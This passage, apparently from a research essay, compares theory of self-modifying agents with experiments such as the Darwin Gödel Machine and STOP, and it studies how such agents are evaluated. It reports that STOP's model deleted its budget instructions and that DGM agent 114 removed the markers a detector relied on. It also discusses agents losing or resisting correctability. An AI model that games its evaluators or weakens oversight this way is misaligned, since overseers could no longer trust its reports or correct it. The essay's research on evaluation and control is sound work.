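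They also examine agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or the wrong discount rate. The possible loss from these errors does not grow with time, because the agent does not modify itself in ways that are worse by its own standards, but it can still be large. With the same γ and an error of 0.01, the formula gives an upper bound on the loss of 2 for a wrong utility function and 99.5 for wrong beliefs.

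These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it.

### Recent theory on agents that learn

Both of those models give the agent beliefs about what a change will do. An agent that improves through trial and error has to infer this from a limited number of examples. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such inferences remain reliable. The answer depends on *capacity*, measured by the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can fit however they are labelled. Polynomials of degree 9, for instance, can fit any assignment of two labels to ten points on a line, so a perfect fit to ten examples is no evidence of learning.

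An agent that can raise the degree whenever this improves its score will end up in that position. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this the *utility–learning tension*, because an edit can raise the agent's utility while weakening the conditions for learning. They prove that the agent keeps a guarantee of learning for every data distribution if and only if all the predictors it could reach by editing itself belong to one family of limited capacity.

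They propose a rule with two requirements. The new version must stay within a family whose capacity is capped in advance, and its error on validation data must satisfy

new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ),

where ε is the largest likely mistake in measuring an error rate. It appears twice because either measurement could be wrong, so every accepted edit very probably lowers the true error by at least τ. If an agent starts with an error rate of 40%, the best possible rate is 10% and τ is 2 points, it can accept at most 15 edits.

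Coding agents satisfy the first requirement in theory, because their capacity is finite. With a fixed and predictable model, programs of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100 can match every possible labelling of at most about 6,640 yes-or-no examples. That limit is far above the 200 SWE-bench tasks on which the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tested its best agents, so in practice the shortage of tasks matters more than the danger of unlimited capacity.

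*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* deals directly with agents built around a frozen model. Let Z be the current failure rate, L the contribution to the overall score from tasks that used to fail, and δ the largest permitted average change, in either direction, on tasks that used to succeed. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

If Z is 20% and δ is 5 points, L must exceed 4 points to guarantee an improvement. This requirement creates a success rate above which the rule cannot approve further improvements, because the rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss and must also allow for measurement error. With pass-or-fail tasks, δ = 5 points and a measurement error of 3 points, that ceiling is about 92.4%. Measuring each candidate's actual losses raises it. In one example from the theory, a real improvement passes the test but leaves the agent with no chance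 of producing another acceptable edit.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the utility–learning tension to safety. An agent also has to respond to signals from human-feedback training and runtime safeguards, and an edit that raises its score may make it less responsive to them. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent resists correction to protect its goals, whereas this agent could lose the ability to be corrected as a side effect of raising its score.

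### Tests instead of proofs

The DGM has much the same structure as Fallenstein and Soares's agent. An untrusted model suggests a change, a trusted part checks it, and the parent remains available if the change fails. However, the DGM checks changes with a set of tasks rather than a proof. A proof covers every case that the axioms describe, while 60 tasks cover only a sample.

In return, the DGM needs no axioms about how its model behaves. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because the evaluator runs each successor and no agent has to prove that its successor reasons soundly. The Vingean principle also causes little difficulty, because the evaluator can run hidden tests on a program repair without anyone predicting how the successor will make it. The procrastination paradox does not arise, since an agent that leaves its tasks to a later version scores zero.

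Unlike the target theorem, tests don't compare a rewrite with everything that might come later. The DGM partly makes up for this by keeping agents that score worse than their parents. Two of these lower-scoring agents were ancestors of its best agent.

### An archive instead of an irreversible switch

A Gödel machine runs only once and keeps no earlier version to return to, so it needs proof that a rewrite will help before adopting it. A system with an archive can recover from a bad edit, even one that leaves the new agent unable to edit code, because it can continue from an earlier agent.

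The theory barely covers edits that fail to do what they were meant to do. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent knows what each modification will do, and name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. In the experiments, a great many edits failed in this way. For example, some of the code that the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) wrote had no effect, and Gödel Agent sometimes performed worse at the end of a run than at the start. For agents like these, ordinary programming mistakes have mattered at least as much as the choice of goals.

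The archive also removes a condition of Tětek and colleagues' 2020 result, in which losses build up because each version chooses the next without outside intervention. The DGM's outer loop scores every child on tasks from the same benchmark, so it can detect a steady decline in programming skill, and it can return to any earlier version. A decline in something the tasks do not measure, such as caution about deleting files, could still build up over generations.

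### An external evaluator instead of the agent's own utility

None of the three agents in the 2016 paper closely resembles a coding agent in the DGM, which carries out a feature request without comparing possible futures. The system as a whole resembles the realistic agent in one way, because it judges each successor by the original standard. It runs each successor to find out how the successor behaves.

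The clearest failures look more like those of the ignorant agent. STOP's model deleted its budget instructions, and agent 114 of the DGM removed the markers that a detector relied on, apparently without regard for their purpose. Agent 114's edit also falls outside the reassuring theorem, which covers changes to an agent's goals and policy but not to the evidence about its performance. Even a perfectly rational agent might make such an edit if its goal were a high score.

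Everitt and colleagues thought it more robust to build agents that do not want to modify themselves harmfully than to try to stop them from doing so, since a highly intelligent agent would probably find a way around the restrictions. Developers have mostly relied on restrictions, such as file permissions and sandboxes. These experiments therefore offer little evidence about how an agent would choose to modify itself without such restrictions.

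### Whether the problem has only moved

Arguably, fixed evaluators avoid the theoretical problems entirely. The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent has to vouch for a reasoner like itself, and in these systems a separate evaluator does this instead. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) had already suggested limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, as one way to avoid such problems. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, one reader prefers to assume a fixed top level, because this might make useful properties easier to prove while the system below it could still become very powerful. People also trust bridges and medicines because they have been tested, without a proof that covers every case.

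However, the evaluator now has to do everything the proof was supposed to do. A proof checker of a few hundred lines can be close to infallible, whereas an edit that looked like tidying defeated agent 114's evaluator. The evaluator also has to keep up with the agents, which SWE-bench Verified failed to do. If a system wrote its own tests, it would need grounds for trusting them, which is the old problem again. Wang, Dorchen and Jin arrive at the same problem from learning theory. Their rule works only if the agent cannot weaken it, so any part that may edit the rule needs its own rule, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

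The first argument seems right about Löb's theorem, and the second about trust in general. Tests replace a problem that has no complete solution in the agent's own logic with one that people can work on piece by piece, by adding tasks, protecting logs and comparing scores with real use. How well this works depends on the task. A program can check a proof or a repaired function even if a much more capable agent wrote it. Nobody has a comparable check for long-term advice. The evaluator there might have to be nearly as capable as the agent, and the Vingean principle applies fully to the evaluator.

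### The case that nobody has tested

The theorists worried most about an agent that chooses its successor by its own goals, cannot return to an earlier version, and changes the part of itself that does the choosing. In a language-model agent, that part is the weights. Existing systems have some of these features, but none has all three. Gödel Agent accepts or rejects its own edits, STOP keeps only its latest improver, and the models in *CoEvoBench* could retrain another agent's weights.

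Because the weights are frozen, every descendant in the DGM consults the same model, so a bad edit can mislead the model's judgement temporarily but cannot alter it permanently. If an agent retrained itself, each change could also affect how it judged the next one. Errors could then compound as Tětek and colleagues describe, and it would matter whether the agent valued the future as a hedonistic or a realistic agent does. Editing a persona file is a weak version of this, because it can change the agent's aims, but anyone with a copy of the old file can undo it.

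Researchers could study this case on a small scale by letting an agent in a simulated game retrain itself hundreds of times, using its own judgement and without access to earlier versions. They would keep a copy of each version outside the simulation and score it by the original goal. They could then repeat the experiment with agents that discount the future at different rates. If the losses grew over time, and grew faster with heavier discounting, that would suggest that the worst case in the 2020 paper is realistic.
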